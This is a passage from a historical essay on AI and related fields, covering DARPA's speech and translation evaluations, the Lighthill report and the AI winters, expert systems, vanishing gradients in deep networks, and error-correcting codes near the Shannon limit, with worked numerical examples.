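Funding had started to return before most researchers adopted statistical methods. Church and Hestness (2019), in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, credit Charles Wayne with restarting American funding in the mid-1980s by emphasising evaluation. They think no other sort of programme could have won support at the time. DARPA had competing groups work on shared data, and a neutral body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), scored the results.

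The usual score for speech recognition is the word error rate, which is the number of words a system gets wrong, leaves out or inserts, divided by the number of words spoken. If a recogniser turns "the box was in the pen" into "the box was in pain", it has left out one word and got another wrong, so its error rate is 2/6, or 33 per cent.

Translation is harder to score because a sentence can have many good translations. White, O'Connell and Carlson (1993) describe how DARPA's 1992 evaluation used a comprehension test and panels that judged how faithful each translation was. The 1993 tests measured adequacy (how much of the original's content the translation kept) and fluency (how well the English read). The systems translated different languages and had different intended uses, so they were hard to compare.

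Earlier results are even harder to compare. ALPAC complained that the government had no reliable way to measure translation quality, and Pierce found success in speech recognition "hard to gauge" even with statistics. American activity in machine translation clearly fell after 1966, but without a common measure it is hard to tell whether performance also stalled.

### Whether this answered Pierce

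Pierce had written of the field's funding that "to sell suckers, one uses deceit and offers glamor". In slides for a course at the University of Pennsylvania (2020), the linguist Mark Liberman presents DARPA's programme as a remedy for this. A neutral scorer and shared data protected funders from deceit, and participants had to disclose their work so that others could learn from it.

Church thought most replies to Pierce missed the point. Pierce doubted whether good test scores meant much, and he considered pattern matching an "artful deception" that could succeed faster than science while explaining little. More test scores for better pattern matchers answer neither objection. Church also noted that speech recognisers did much worse outside the laboratory, and that neither field had yet produced something almost everyone would use almost every day. He expected the easy gains to run out eventually,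 and advised researchers to return to the basic scientific questions when they did.

Speech researchers disagreed about how to match human accuracy. Some argued that their systems made only about ten times as many errors as people and that steady improvement would close the gap. *Speech Recognition Technology* criticizes that position and calls for a revolution in thinking and more basic research.

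Ordinary phones now transcribe speech and translate text, which comes much closer to meeting Church's test of everyday use. The neural networks behind this are still pattern matchers, so Pierce's scientific complaint holds up better than his practical one. Language models also offer a way around Bar-Hillel's objection, because they can learn facts about boxes and playpens from text without anyone compiling a universal encyclopedia. His own sentence is no longer a good test of this because it has been in print for more than sixty years, often with the answer attached. He had also warned that a trick for handling one such sentence would fail on the next.

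## The Lighthill report, expert systems and the AI winters

Histories of AI commonly list two winters. The first supposedly followed a 1973 report in which James Lighthill, a British applied mathematician, attacked much of the field. That downturn hit Britain and a few American laboratories while AI as a whole kept growing. The second was much broader and followed the collapse, in the late 1980s, of the market for expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's knowledge as written rules. It began two or three years after researchers had publicly warned that it might come.

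### The combinatorial explosion

Lighthill wrote his survey for the Science Research Council, the main funder of British university science. He had never worked on AI, and he spent two months reading the literature and consulting researchers. The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) contains his survey and several replies to it. Lighthill divided AI into advanced automation, computer models of the brain and nervous system, and a "bridge" between the two. He called the bridge building robots, and it included most work on general problem solving. He thought automation and brain modelling had achieved something, though less than their researchers had hoped, and that the bridge had failed.

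Lighthill, a mathematician, picked out one general cause, the combinatorial explosion, which is the rapid growth in the number of possible combinations as a problem gets larger. In chess, for example, a player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position, so a program that looks two turns ahead has 35 × 35 = 1,225 positions to consider. Ten turns ahead, five by each player, there are 35¹⁰, or about 2.8 quadrillion. At a million positions a second, that takes 87 years. A computer a thousand times as fast would finish in a month, but running it for the full 87 years would extend the search by not quite two turns. Lighthill wrote that in theorem-proving programs, the explosion rapidly cancelled out the benefit of faster computers.

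Lighthill found that the combinatorial explosion was an obstacle in other areas too. He admired SHRDLU, a program by Terry Winograd of MIT that held a typed conversation about blocks on an imaginary table, but he expected the explosion to prevent its methods from working in a much wider world. He thought programs did well only when people had put in a lot of knowledge about the particular task. The best chess programs played like county club players, and he gave most of the credit for that to the people who had worked out how the programs should evaluate a position.

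Researchers soon used the theory of computation to describe the obstacle more exactly. Thomas Haigh, a historian of computing, writes in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* (Communications of the ACM, 2023) that they found the key problems in planning, learning and reasoning to be "NP-complete (or worse)". A problem is in the class NP if a proposed answer can be checked quickly, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in the class, because a quick method for solving any one of them would give a quick method for solving every problem in NP. One is deciding whether a list of conditions on yes-or-no choices can all be met at once. Checking one combination of choices is quick, but 60 choices have 2⁶⁰ combinations, or about a billion billion.

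Most computer scientists believe that no exact method can be quick in every case, however large, though nobody has proved it. Even if they are right, programs could still solve most of the cases people meet, or settle for a good answer instead of the best one. Machines need not stay worse than people, since there is no reason to think that brains solve the hard cases quickly either. Haigh reports in a later column, *Between the Booms* (Communications of the ACM, 2024), that by the early 2000s research on constraint satisfaction, a broad family of problems like the one about yes-or-no choices, was producing techniques with wide industrial uses.

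### McCarthy's reply

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, objected in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* (1974) that Lighthill discussed the combinatorial explosion as if it were a recent disappointment. McCarthy said that the field had recognised it from the beginning, and that "heuristic" usually meant a device for reducing it. A chess program might follow up only the five most promising moves at each turn. Ten turns then give 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million positions, which take ten seconds to search instead of 87 years. But the program may throw away the right move, which McCarthy said was how chess programs usually went wrong in practice. He added that Lighthill had mistakenly thought their success depended on how they judged the final position.

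His other main complaint was that Lighthill's categories left out the main aim of AI research, which was to study problem solving independently of its uses and of how brains do it. "Lighthill had his shot at AI and missed," he wrote, but he also listed the field's real faults. Too many papers reported that a computer had done something new without explaining how. Inventors of general schemes had also published predictions with specific dates, and these had failed.

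If McCarthy was right about the combinatorial explosion, AI researchers had been aware of their field's best-known obstacle for almost two decades, and the field had grown anyway. They would then have learned little from Lighthill's report, although it may have been news to the council that funded them.

### How the report came about

The council also had its own reasons for wanting a critical review. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, used Lighthill's papers and other archives to show that the council gave a "preliminary steer" to a report that looked independent. Agar also found that Lighthill believed throughout his career that the best research was closely tied to practical problems. Someone with that view would have disliked the "bridge" category even if its programs had coped well with the combinatorial explosion.

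Jon Bushell, an archivist at the Royal Society, writes that the main British centres, Edinburgh and Sussex, both wanted expensive American computers, and that the council seems to have worried about the cost. He adds that Donald Michie's department at Edinburgh was quarrelling over administrative work and access to equipment. One of its senior members, Christopher Longuet-Higgins, sided with Lighthill in print and left for Sussex in 1974. Haigh goes further than Agar, saying that the council commissioned the report specifically to justify taking money from Michie's laboratory. In a 1982 letter that Agar found, Lighthill claimed that his report had helped AI at Edinburgh to flourish while Michie "moved to the sidelines".

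The report did have consequences. According to Bushell, British funding for basic AI research dried up quickly. The overview in an online copy of the report adds that British academics and the council itself lost confidence in AI for almost a decade. But the report is a poor example of a newly discovered limit ending a field, because the limit was already known and the council was leaning towards a critical verdict before Lighthill wrote it.

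### Counting the first winter

Haigh tested the idea of a worldwide AI winter in the 1970s by looking at the membership of SIGART, the AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main American society for computer scientists. SIGART had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by the middle of 1978. It therefore grew by about 23 per cent a year during what should have been the worst years of the winter. The ACM as a whole grew by less than 50 per cent between 1969 and 1978, or under 5 per cent a year.

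A few elite American laboratories did have a harder time. ARPA had given them large sums without competitive review or firm commitments to produce anything in particular. In 1973 Congress barred it from funding work that did not directly serve military needs. Haigh points out that people from these laboratories gave the keynote speeches and wrote the memoirs, so their bad years came to be remembered as everyone's. Even there the damage may have been modest. Ronald Ohlander, an official at the agency, said in a 1984 discussion, reproduced in *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985), that it had sacrificed its speech programme in the 1970s but that "the bulk of the AI program stayed intact". (He had not been there at the time and was going by what colleagues told him.)

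Membership figures rule out a general exodus, but they are weaker evidence that AI was gaining ground. Joining a society costs little, and SIGART's own bulletin said that the field included people in other subjects who merely thought AI might be relevant to them. Computer science was also expanding quickly. Haigh's *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (2024), a Communications of the ACM column on the 1980s, says that American universities awarded 2,388 bachelor's degrees in computer science in 1970–71 and 15,121 ten years later. That is a rise of about 20 per cent a year, only slightly slower than SIGART's growth.

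Haigh also counted how often the phrase "artificial intelligence" appeared in books. Its use stalled in the mid-1960s, which most histories treat as a golden age, then grew steadily through the 1970s. However, the count includes books that call AI impossible as well as books that celebrate it, and critics were active in those years.

Neither number measures performance. Textbooks featured SHRDLU for decades, yet Winograd later admitted that he had carefully scripted its famous conversation and that the program had never worked reliably, even with its blocks. As far as anyone can tell without a shared benchmark, activity grew in the 1970s but performance was disappointing. This counts against the strong form of the claim, because people kept joining a field whose limits were publicly known.

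Some researchers still say there was a first AI winter. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, dates it from the mid-1970s to 1980 and blames the failure of logic-based methods to cope with real problems, but gives no figures. The disagreement is partly about whether to measure funding, which fell in Britain and at some leading American laboratories, or the number of people interested in AI, which rose.

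### Expert systems

Giving a program more knowledge can contain the combinatorial explosion by leaving it fewer possibilities to try. Lighthill had praised Dendral, a Stanford program that worked out chemical structures from mass-spectrometer data, because its makers had supplied so much detailed chemistry, but he considered the need for such detail a serious setback for AI. Edward Feigenbaum, who led the work on Dendral, turned this use of detailed knowledge into a general method. A "knowledge engineer" interviewed a specialist, wrote the answers down as rules and ran them on test cases. When the program made a mistake, the engineer traced the chain of rules behind it and asked the specialist what to change. Feigenbaum claimed that a few hundred good rules could match a professional's decisions.

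The most famous commercial example was XCON, also called R1, which worked out how to configure the computers that customers ordered from the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). It started with 480 rules. DEC said that XCON and a related system saved more than $40 million a year.

Expert systems had two well-known weaknesses. One was brittleness, meaning they gave unreliable answers in cases at or beyond the edge of their rules. Suppose a program for mechanics has the rule "if the engine will not turn and the headlights are dim, the battery is flat". If the engine will not turn for some other reason and snow is covering the headlights, the program will still diagnose a flat battery, because it has no information about snow and no way to detect that anything is missing.

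The other was the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck, the slow and costly work of getting knowledge out of people and into rules. This work continued after the system went into use, because products change and a new rule can conflict with an old one. A set of 480 rules contains 480 × 479 / 2 = 114,960 pairs, and doubling the rules roughly quadruples the pairs. The rules in most pairs are unrelated, but somebody has to know which ones are related.

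Doug Lenat, a former Stanford researcher, tried to fix brittleness by writing down ordinary common sense as well. His project, Cyc, took its name from "encyclopedia" and was close to the kind of project that Bar-Hillel had dismissed as absurd. Lenat thought that after about 2,000 person-years, the program could learn the rest by reading. Haigh says that it proved impossible to build a single consistent collection of knowledge, although the project survived and eventually reached 30 million rules.

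### The warning of 1984

Most of these problems came up at the 1984 annual meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, in the panel on the "dark ages" of AI at which Ohlander spoke. Drew McDermott of Yale described a worst case for the next five years, in which the military programme Strategic Computing, which included a self-driving vehicle, would collapse, Japan's Fifth Generation computing project would go nowhere, every start-up would fail, and nobody would be able to get money for anything connected with AI. He said some people called this an "AI Winter", but he did not think it was likely.

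Roger Schank, also of Yale, was more worried. Large companies were setting up AI groups with people who had barely studied the subject, and he expected their bosses to complain to senior people at the Pentagon when the results disappointed them. B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University described the bottleneck without using the word. He said it was hard to teach people to work out how an expert's knowledge fits together, and AI would get the blame when people who could not do it failed. He also mocked the idea that faster machines with 30,000 rules would solve the problem. When an audience member asked for successful systems other than XCON, its designer, John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon, named several but did not know how much money they saved.

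John McDermott also disputed the reasoning behind the panel. He argued that people who found their expectations were too high would become better informed and would have no reason to abandon the technology. If he was right, knowing the limits of expert systems would have made customers use them more sensibly.

The warnings made little visible difference at first. Senator puts investment in expert systems at around $1 billion in 1985. Combined attendance at AI conferences did not peak until 1986, and DARPA dropped the self-driving vehicle only at the end of 1987. Haigh, in the slides *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), says everything in Drew McDermott's worst case had happened by 1989. This is an exaggeration, because by Senator's account the expert-system company Carnegie Group lasted until 1998 and another, Teknowledge, until at least 2007.

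### What ended the boom

Customers found that they had to hire new experts to maintain software meant to replace experts. By 1989, DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its internal expert systems. Few companies could afford that, particularly since the boom had driven up the wages of AI specialists. Firms that sold empty "shells" had automated only the cheap part of the job, and customers still had to pay for writing the rules, which cost more.

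Several companies made special workstations to run Lisp, the main programming language of AI. Their business collapsed when cheaper general-purpose computers, from makers with far more customers, overtook these workstations. The cause was not a limit of expert systems, which could run on the new machines too. But even good expert systems often had little effect on productivity. Senator gives the example of medical diagnosis, which is only a small part of a doctor's job.

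Senator also comes close to the strong form of the claim. He writes that people came to see expert systems as "a failed technology" as they began to understand the systems' main limits. But researchers had discussed several of those limits in 1984, before the boom peaked, and customers mostly gave up after paying to maintain the systems themselves. Haigh's comparison with relational databases also suggests that the burden of maintenance drove customers away. Relational databases, too, began as a bold idea of doubtful practicality, and university-linked start-ups turned them into products. But companies could use them without a permanent staff of scarce specialists, and the firms that sold them, such as Oracle, did very well.

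The rules used in expert systems never disappeared. Companies called them "business logic" in the 1990s, and database systems adopted them as a feature. At an annual conference on deployed AI applications, which began in 1989, the word "expert" appeared in 6 of 30 titles in the first year and 8 of 21 in 1991, then fell unevenly to 1 of 17 in 1995. Counting only work sold as "expert systems" therefore makes the collapse look steeper than it was.

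### Research during the winter

Attendance at AI conferences fell sharply after 1986, reached its lowest point around 1999 and did not fully recover until the early 2010s. Haigh has seen no evidence that universities dropped their AI courses or that established staff left in large numbers. But grants became harder to get, which left fewer opportunities for doctoral students and young researchers.

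Performance still improved, often through methods that dealt with faults in the old ones. In 1988 Judea Pearl of the University of California published his main book on Bayesian networks, which replace firm rules with probabilities that change as evidence comes in. Suppose that 40 per cent of cars that fail to start have a flat battery, and the headlights look dim on 90 per cent of those cars and on 5 per cent of the others. Dim headlights then raise the probability of a flat battery from 40 per cent to 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.03), or about 92 per cent. If we then add the evidence that snow is covering the lamps, which makes them look dim 90 per cent of the time whatever the state of the battery, the probability returns to 40 per cent. Somebody still has to build the effect of snow into the network, so Bayesian networks deal with uncertainty better than with the bottleneck.

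Other researchers avoided the bottleneck by letting programs learn from data. In 1984 an IBM speech recogniser with a 5,000-word vocabulary took a mainframe all night to process each sentence. By the end of the 1990s, home computers could transcribe continuous speech. Lighthill had thought that handwritten characters were "completely out of reach" for computers, but in 1996 a manufacturer began equipping its cheque-reading machines with a Bell Labs neural network that read handwritten digits. IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence* adds that the cheap computers that displaced expert systems gave neural-network researchers the computing power they needed.

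Haigh thinks that the loss of faith in the dominant approach made room for these rival ideas. But IBM's speech group did not call its work AI, and many neural-network researchers preferred other conferences, so the attendance figures leave out some of the people behind the achievements.

### Limits, promises and money

AI was unusually vulnerable to changes in its sponsors' opinions because it had few products to sell. Its researchers relied on a handful of government agencies and had to persuade them that spectacular success was close. In 1960 Herbert Simon, another of its founders, promised that in "much less than 25 years" machines would be able to do any human job in an organisation. Such promises brought in money, but they also made ordinary slow progress look like failure.

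In Britain, funders' decisions explain the downturn better than the combinatorial explosion does. Funding returned after a review in 1982, through a national computing effort called the Alvey Programme, when governments feared falling behind Japan, even though the explosion was as bad as it had been in 1973. For the American laboratories that lost ARPA money in the 1970s, the change in the law is enough to explain the loss.

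Expert systems seem to have collapsed much more because of their limits than because those limits were published. The limits did more damage because promises had led companies to expect something cheap and easy. AI funding and publications rose steadily in South Korea in the late 1980s and early 1990s, even though researchers there could read the same criticisms. American companies learned the limits of expert systems mainly by paying to run them, and they would have had those costs even without the 1984 panel.

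## Vanishing gradients and the training of deep networks

Backpropagation made neural networks popular again in 1986, but it worked badly in networks with many layers. In 1991 a student in Munich worked out why, and in 1994 three other researchers published an analysis of the same problem. By 2000 neural networks had gone out of fashion at the leading machine-learning conferences, and they did not fully recover until after 2012. The weak form of the claim predicts this order of events. But the people who had described the problem kept working on it, and their critics mostly objected to other things.

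### Why the training signal fades

Backpropagation sends the error signal back from the output, multiplying it at each layer by the slope of a unit's response curve and by the weight of the connection between layers. The signal for an early layer is therefore a product that includes roughly one slope and one weight for each layer above it. Josef Hochreiter's 1991 diploma thesis at the Technical University of Munich, *Untersuchungen zu dynamischen neuronalen Netzen*, analysed how this product shrinks or grows exponentially with depth.

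Suppose a network has ten layers with one unit in each, and every weight is 1. The units use the sigmoid curve from the exclusive-or example, whose slope y(1 − y) is at most 0.25. The signal for the last layer's weight contains one slope, but the signal for the first layer's weight contains the product of ten, which is at most 0.25¹⁰, or about one millionth. Even with every slope at its maximum, the first layer learns about 262,000 (4⁹) times more slowly than the last.

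Larger weights can make up for this, but only within a narrow range. With weights of 4 and slopes of 0.25, each factor is 1 and the signal reaches the first layer unchanged. With weights of 8, each factor is 2, and the first layer's signal is 2⁹ = 512 times as strong as the last layer's, which makes training unstable. If the weights are 4 but the units' outputs have drifted to 0.9, where the slope is only 0.09, the first layer gets about a ten-thousandth of the last layer's signal. Real layers have many units, so each factor is a matrix instead of a single number, as El Hihi and Bengio explain in *Hierarchical Recurrent Neural Networks for Long-term Dependencies*, but the product can shrink or grow in the same way.

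The problem is especially bad in recurrent networks, which take in a sequence one item at a time and feed their own state back in at the next step. Training one on a 100-word sentence is like training a network about 100 layers deep. *Learning Long-Term Dependencies with Gradient Descent is Difficult* (Bengio, Simard and Frasconi, 1994) showed that recurrent networks get harder to train the longer they must retain information before using it.

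They also found that the problem is most severe when the network has to store information reliably. For example, suppose a unit feeds its output back to itself with a weight of 2, through a curve (tanh) that runs from −1 to 1. Its output settles near 0.96 or −0.96, so it can store a yes or a no. A small disturbance shrinks to about a sixth of its size at each step, which protects the stored value from noise. But backpropagation relies on the effects of small changes, and these shrink at the same rate, to about one sixty-millionth of their original size after ten steps.

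This was a limit of a method, since nothing in mathematics stops anyone from designing a network whose factors stay close to 1.

### Keeping the factors close to one

Hochreiter and his thesis supervisor, Jürgen Schmidhuber, published the first major remedy in 1997. Their long short-term memory (LSTM) has memory cells that carry their contents from one step to the next with a weight of exactly 1, so a signal passing through them doesn't shrink. A weight of 0.99 would reduce the signal to about 0.00004 of its original size after 1,000 steps. Trainable gates control when the network writes to and reads from a cell. In tests, LSTM learned to connect events more than 1,000 steps apart.

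Networks without feedback needed other remedies. In 2006 Geoffrey Hinton and Ruslan Salakhutdinov trained a network one layer at a time, then used the resulting weights as the starting point for backpropagation. Their network with three hidden layers misclassified 1.2 per cent of the handwritten digits in the MNIST benchmark, compared with 1.6 per cent for the best earlier network of a similar kind that started from random weights.

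Four years later Xavier Glorot and Yoshua Bengio showed that random starting weights could also work if they were the right size. For example, if a unit adds up 100 inputs, the weights should typically be about 0.1, so that the total varies about as much as each input. The signal then keeps roughly the same strength from layer to layer. In networks with five hidden layers, a version of this rule cut the error rate on pictures of simple shapes from 27 to 16 per cent.

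A rectified linear unit outputs zero if its total input is negative and otherwise outputs that total, so its slope is 1 whenever it is active. The slopes of ten active units in a row multiply the signal by 1, while those of ten sigmoids would multiply it by a millionth at most. AlexNet, an eight-layer network by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton, used rectified linear units in 2012. In a smaller test, a four-layer network with these units reached a given training error six times as fast as one with tanh units.

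In 2015 Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy of Google introduced batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's totals during training so that they average zero and have a standard spread. This keeps units away from the flat ends of their activation curves. With the method, a network with more than 20 layers matched its earlier accuracy in a fourteenth of the training steps. Researchers still disagree about why it works.

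Later that year Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft added residual connections, shortcuts that add a block's input to its output. If the block alone would multiply the signal by f, the shortcut makes the factor 1 + f, which is near 1 when f is tiny. Without shortcuts, a 34-layer network had a higher error rate on photographs than an 18-layer one, 28.5 per cent against 27.9. Adding shortcuts cut the 34-layer network's error rate to 25.0 per cent, and the group then trained a 152-layer network.

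He and colleagues thought that vanishing gradients were unlikely to be what was holding back the networks without shortcuts, because those networks already used normalisation. Very deep networks had a second problem that researchers could find only once vanishing gradients were under control.

### How neural networks went out of fashion

Many researchers had meanwhile moved to support vector machines (SVMs), which appeared in 1992. An SVM separates two classes of examples with the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. Its training problem is convex, meaning that the error surface is shaped like a bowl, and going downhill always leads to the lowest point. A neural network's error surface can have many hollows, so training may stop in one where the error is still high.

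Much of the criticism of neural networks concerned this missing guarantee. *Neurons spike back* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018), a history based partly on interviews, describes the years from 1995 to 2007 as very lean. Conferences rejected papers on neural networks, and a small group around Hinton, Bengio and Yann LeCun depended on support from the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research. One computer-vision researcher remembered that only five laboratories in the world could get the networks to work. A deep-learning pioneer recalled that SVM supporters routinely answered his group's papers with "they're not convex!" When the NIPS conference rejected the group's papers in 2007, it held its own meeting at a nearby hotel, where LeCun told the audience that machine learning suffered from "convexitis".

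NIPS was founded for research on neural networks. Yet in 2000 its organisers pointed out that submissions with "neural networks" in the title were less likely to be accepted, while those with "support vector machines" were more likely to be, according to Simard, Steinkraus and Platt in *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis* (2003). *Clustering and Model Selection via Penalized Likelihood for Different-sized Categorical Data Vectors* (2017), which includes a statistical analysis of NIPS papers from 1987 to 2015, found that SVMs were most popular in the late 1990s and that the older vocabulary of neural networks steadily declined. Part of that decline was only a change of terms, because researchers began to write about "deep learning" after 2011.

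Broader counts do not show a collapse. Cardon and colleagues searched the Web of Science, a database covering many subjects, and found 106,278 publications with terms such as "artificial neural network" and 65,522 with terms from symbolic AI such as "expert system". Later work began to cite the neural-network group more often than the symbolic group in the mid-1990s, just as the lean years began. This could have happened even if both fields were shrinking, as long as symbolic AI shrank faster, and the search also includes engineers who applied small networks to their own problems. Even so, neural networks seem to have lost standing among machine-learning specialists without losing their users elsewhere.

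The specialists did not all switch to SVMs either. MIT Technology Review analysed 16,625 abstracts from an online collection of AI papers and found that researchers also tried Bayesian networks and evolutionary algorithms before neural networks took over.

### Depth, data and computing power

*Using the Full-text Content of Academic Articles to Identify and Evaluate Algorithm* (2020), a study of language-processing papers, attributes the lull to competition from statistical methods, the difficulty of training more layers and a lack of computing power. The handwriting experiments by Simard and colleagues help to separate these causes, because they varied the training data and used networks too shallow for vanishing gradients to matter much. They trained their networks on 50,000 MNIST images, in some runs adding stretched and distorted versions, then compared the results with published ones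 on 10,000 test images:

| System | Distorted images added | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Network with one hidden layer | None | 1.6% |
| Network with one hidden layer | Simple (shifts, rotations, skewing) | 1.1% |
| Network with one hidden layer | Elastic (imitating unsteady hands) | 0.7% |
| Best SVM | Simple | 0.6% |
| Convolutional network | Simple | 0.6% |
| Convolutional network | Elastic | 0.4% |

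A convolutional network reuses the same small set of weights across the whole picture. With simple distortions of the training images, it only tied with the best SVM, and the record error rate of 0.4 per cent came from better training data. Extra data cut the errors of the shallowest network by more than half. Hardware had become about 30 times faster in eight years, which let the group train for hundreds of passes through the data. The group thought research had slowed because people believed good results required "arcane black magic", even though some of the old tricks had only been ways to cope with slow computers.

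Neural networks were also winning elsewhere. According to Schmidhuber's survey *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014), SVMs and other methods dominated many applications around 2000, but a group of networks with two hidden layers won a contest at NIPS itself in 2003. Performance on these tasks kept improving while neural networks were unpopular.

SVMs worked very well on small data sets, and for years most data sets were small. LeCun's early work on postcodes used 9,298 digits. A computer-vision researcher told Cardon and colleagues that LeCun would say his ten-layer network did as well as an SVM, that people saw no reason to switch, and that he blamed the shortage of data. By 2012 the ImageNet contest offered 1.2 million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories, and graphics processors could train some networks up to 70 times faster than ordinary processors. AlexNet won with an error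 rate of 15.3 per cent, against 26.2 per cent for the runner-up, where an answer counted as right if the correct label was among the model's five best guesses. When LeCun was asked at the presentation whether such models were fundamentally different from his own of the 1980s, he reportedly said "they're exactly the same".

He was exaggerating, since AlexNet's rectified units dealt with part of the vanishing-gradient problem, and removing any of its middle layers lowered its accuracy. Depth clearly helped once there was enough training data. But for most of the lull, scarce data and slow computers look like the larger causes, because they limited shallow networks too and gave deep ones no chance to show an advantage. The exception is long sequences, where the vanishing gradient was the main obstacle and LSTM offered a way past it as early as 1997.

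### Researchers who kept to their subjects

AlexNet's success left many established researchers with expertise in methods that were losing ground. In *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, Bao and Li (2025) identified 5,359 people who had published at NIPS or its sister conference ICML between 2003 and 2012, and followed their papers there until 2022. They measured persistence on a scale from 0 to 100, by how closely the wording of a person's new papers matched that of their earlier ones. They measured impact by how a paper's citation count ranked among papers from the same conference and year.

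Persistence made no clear difference to impact before 2013. Afterwards, each extra 10 points of persistence was associated with a drop in impact of about 1.8 percentile points. People whose new work overlapped with their old work by 25 to 50 per cent gained the most impact, and prolific authors changed direction least. Meanwhile, both conferences moved closer to the topics of ICLR, a new conference devoted to deep learning, and the field advanced quickly while some of its members lost influence.

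Those members kept working, and persistent researchers published more papers than others both before and after AlexNet, so counting papers would miss their loss of influence. The effect is small, and the full model explains only about 3 per cent of the variation in impact. Someone who had worked on neural networks since 2003 and carried on would also score highly on persistence, so a high score does not necessarily indicate loyalty to old methods. Bao and Li admit that citations partly reflect how fashionable a topic is.

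### From diagnosis to cure

LSTM came six years after Hochreiter's thesis, and the remedies for networks without feedback took from 2006 to 2015. The researchers who diagnosed vanishing gradients kept working on neural networks, though they should have been among the first to leave if that knowledge drove people away. Hochreiter helped invent LSTM, Bengio worked on starting weights, and Simard, who had co-written the 1994 paper, set the MNIST record in 2003. The diagnosis helped them because it identified the quantity a better design had to control.

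The argument over convexity supports the strong form of the claim better. Neural networks were also known to lack a guarantee that training would find the global optimum, and reviewers seem to have held this against them even when the results were competitive. The field probably lost some researchers and some years as a result. But SVMs would have attracted people anyway, since they were easier to train and did well on the data sets of the time, and neural networks became popular again without the guarantee.

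## Error-correcting codes and the Shannon limit

Coding theory is the study of how to send data reliably over noisy links. Unlike the fields described so far, it has had a proven limit from the start. Claude Shannon of Bell Labs founded the subject in 1948 by proving how fast any such link can carry data. Engineers took almost 50 years to get close to that speed, and one of them told his colleagues in 1971 that the field was dead.

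### What Shannon proved

Suppose that a link flips one bit in ten at random. Sending every bit three times and taking a majority vote cuts the error rate to 2.8 per cent but takes three times as long. Sending every bit five times cuts the rate to 0.9 per cent but takes five times as long. *Closing in on the Perfect Code* (Guizzo, 2004) explains that before Shannon, engineers thought fewer errors always required more repetition or more power.

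Shannon proved that every noisy channel has a capacity, and that some code can make errors as rare as the user likes at any rate below it but not above it. The link in the example has a capacity of 0.53 data bits per transmitted bit, so a good enough code could make errors that rare with fewer than two transmitted bits per data bit.

For a channel with Gaussian noise, such as the hiss in a radio receiver, the capacity in bits per second is

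C = W log₂(1 + S/N),

where W is the bandwidth in hertz and S/N is the power of the signal divided by that of the noise. If the bandwidth is 3,000 hertz and the signal is 1,000 times as strong as the noise, the capacity is about 29,900 bits per second. Doubling the signal's power raises it only to about 32,900.

Shannon proved that a long code chosen at random would almost certainly be good, though according to Science News, coding theorists liked to say that the codes they knew about were exceptions. His proof did not include a practical code. With a random code, a receiver would have to compare the incoming signal with every possible message, which means about 10³⁰¹ comparisons for messages of 1,000 bits.

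### The gap in decibels

Engineers measure the gap to the Shannon limit in decibels (dB), which are ten times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of the power used to the minimum power. A gap of 3 dB means using about twice the minimum. To send two bits per second per hertz, the formula requires a signal at least 2² − 1 = 3 times as strong as the noise. Without a code, keeping errors down to one bit in 100,000 at this rate takes a signal 18.2 times as strong as the noise, which is about six times the minimum, or a gap of 7.8 dB.

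| Code | Date | Gap to the Shannon limit | Power used, as a multiple of the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| No code | – | 7.8 dB | 6.0 |
| Hamming code, 31 bits long | 1950 | 7.5 dB | 5.6 |
| Reed–Muller code, 31 bits long | 1954 | 7.9 dB | 6.2 |
| Code for NASA's Mariner spacecraft | 1969 | 6.8 dB | 4.8 |
| NASA standard, first used on Voyager | 1977 | 2.5 dB | 1.8 |
| Turbo code | 1993 | 0.7 dB | 1.2 |
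| Best low-density parity-check code, simulated | 2001 | 0.04 dB | 1.01 |

*Channel Coding*, a 2006 history by the coding researchers Costello and Forney, gives the signal strengths and power savings from which the gaps for the Hamming, Reed–Muller and Mariner codes are calculated, and it gives the other gaps directly. Each gap is measured from the limit at that code's own speed, because the codes run at different speeds. The last figure is for one error in a million bits, and the others are for one in 100,000. Guizzo puts the gap just before turbo codes higher, at about 3.5 dB.

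The codes of the 1950s made almost no progress by this measure. The Hamming code saved 0.9 dB of power and the Reed–Muller code saved 1.6 dB, but both sent fewer data bits in the same bandwidth, and slower transmission needs less power anyway.

The space programme had good reasons to pay for better codes. It had bandwidth to spare but very little power, and the decoder, the complicated part, could stay on the ground. Massey (1992), in *Deep-Space Communications and Coding*, recalls that in the mid-1960s each decibel was worth about $1 million. Engineers who radio measurements down from test aircraft also had access to Shannon's theorem, but they took up coding decades later. *A History of Channel Coding in Aeronautical Mobile Telemetry and Deep-Space Telemetry* (2024) attributes the delay to scarce bandwidth, encryption that interfered with decoding, and customers who did not trust codes.

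### The "coding is dead" workshop

In June 1970, IEEE Spectrum claimed in its introduction to an article by David Forney that Shannon's theory had gone from "unusable existence theorems" to the basis of modern space communications. Ten months later, the first IEEE Communication Theory Workshop met in St. Petersburg, Florida, and became famous as the "coding is dead" workshop.

No written record of the meeting seems to survive. The story comes mainly from a column, quoted by Costello and Forney, that the communications engineer Bob Lucky wrote about 20 years later. Lucky remembered a talk in which Ned Weldon said that he and the other coding theorists were a small, inbred group that had been isolated from reality for too long. Weldon's only slide showed rats that psychologists had penned together.

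This was one speaker's opinion, and others disputed it immediately. Irwin Jacobs, a founder of the company Linkabit, stood up at the back with an integrated circuit in his hand and said, "This is the future of coding." Elwyn Berlekamp, another coding theorist, said much the same. They were right in the end, but Andrew Viterbi, another of Linkabit's founders, told the San Diego Technology Archive (2006) that a decoder chip the company made between 1972 and 1975 almost bankrupted it.

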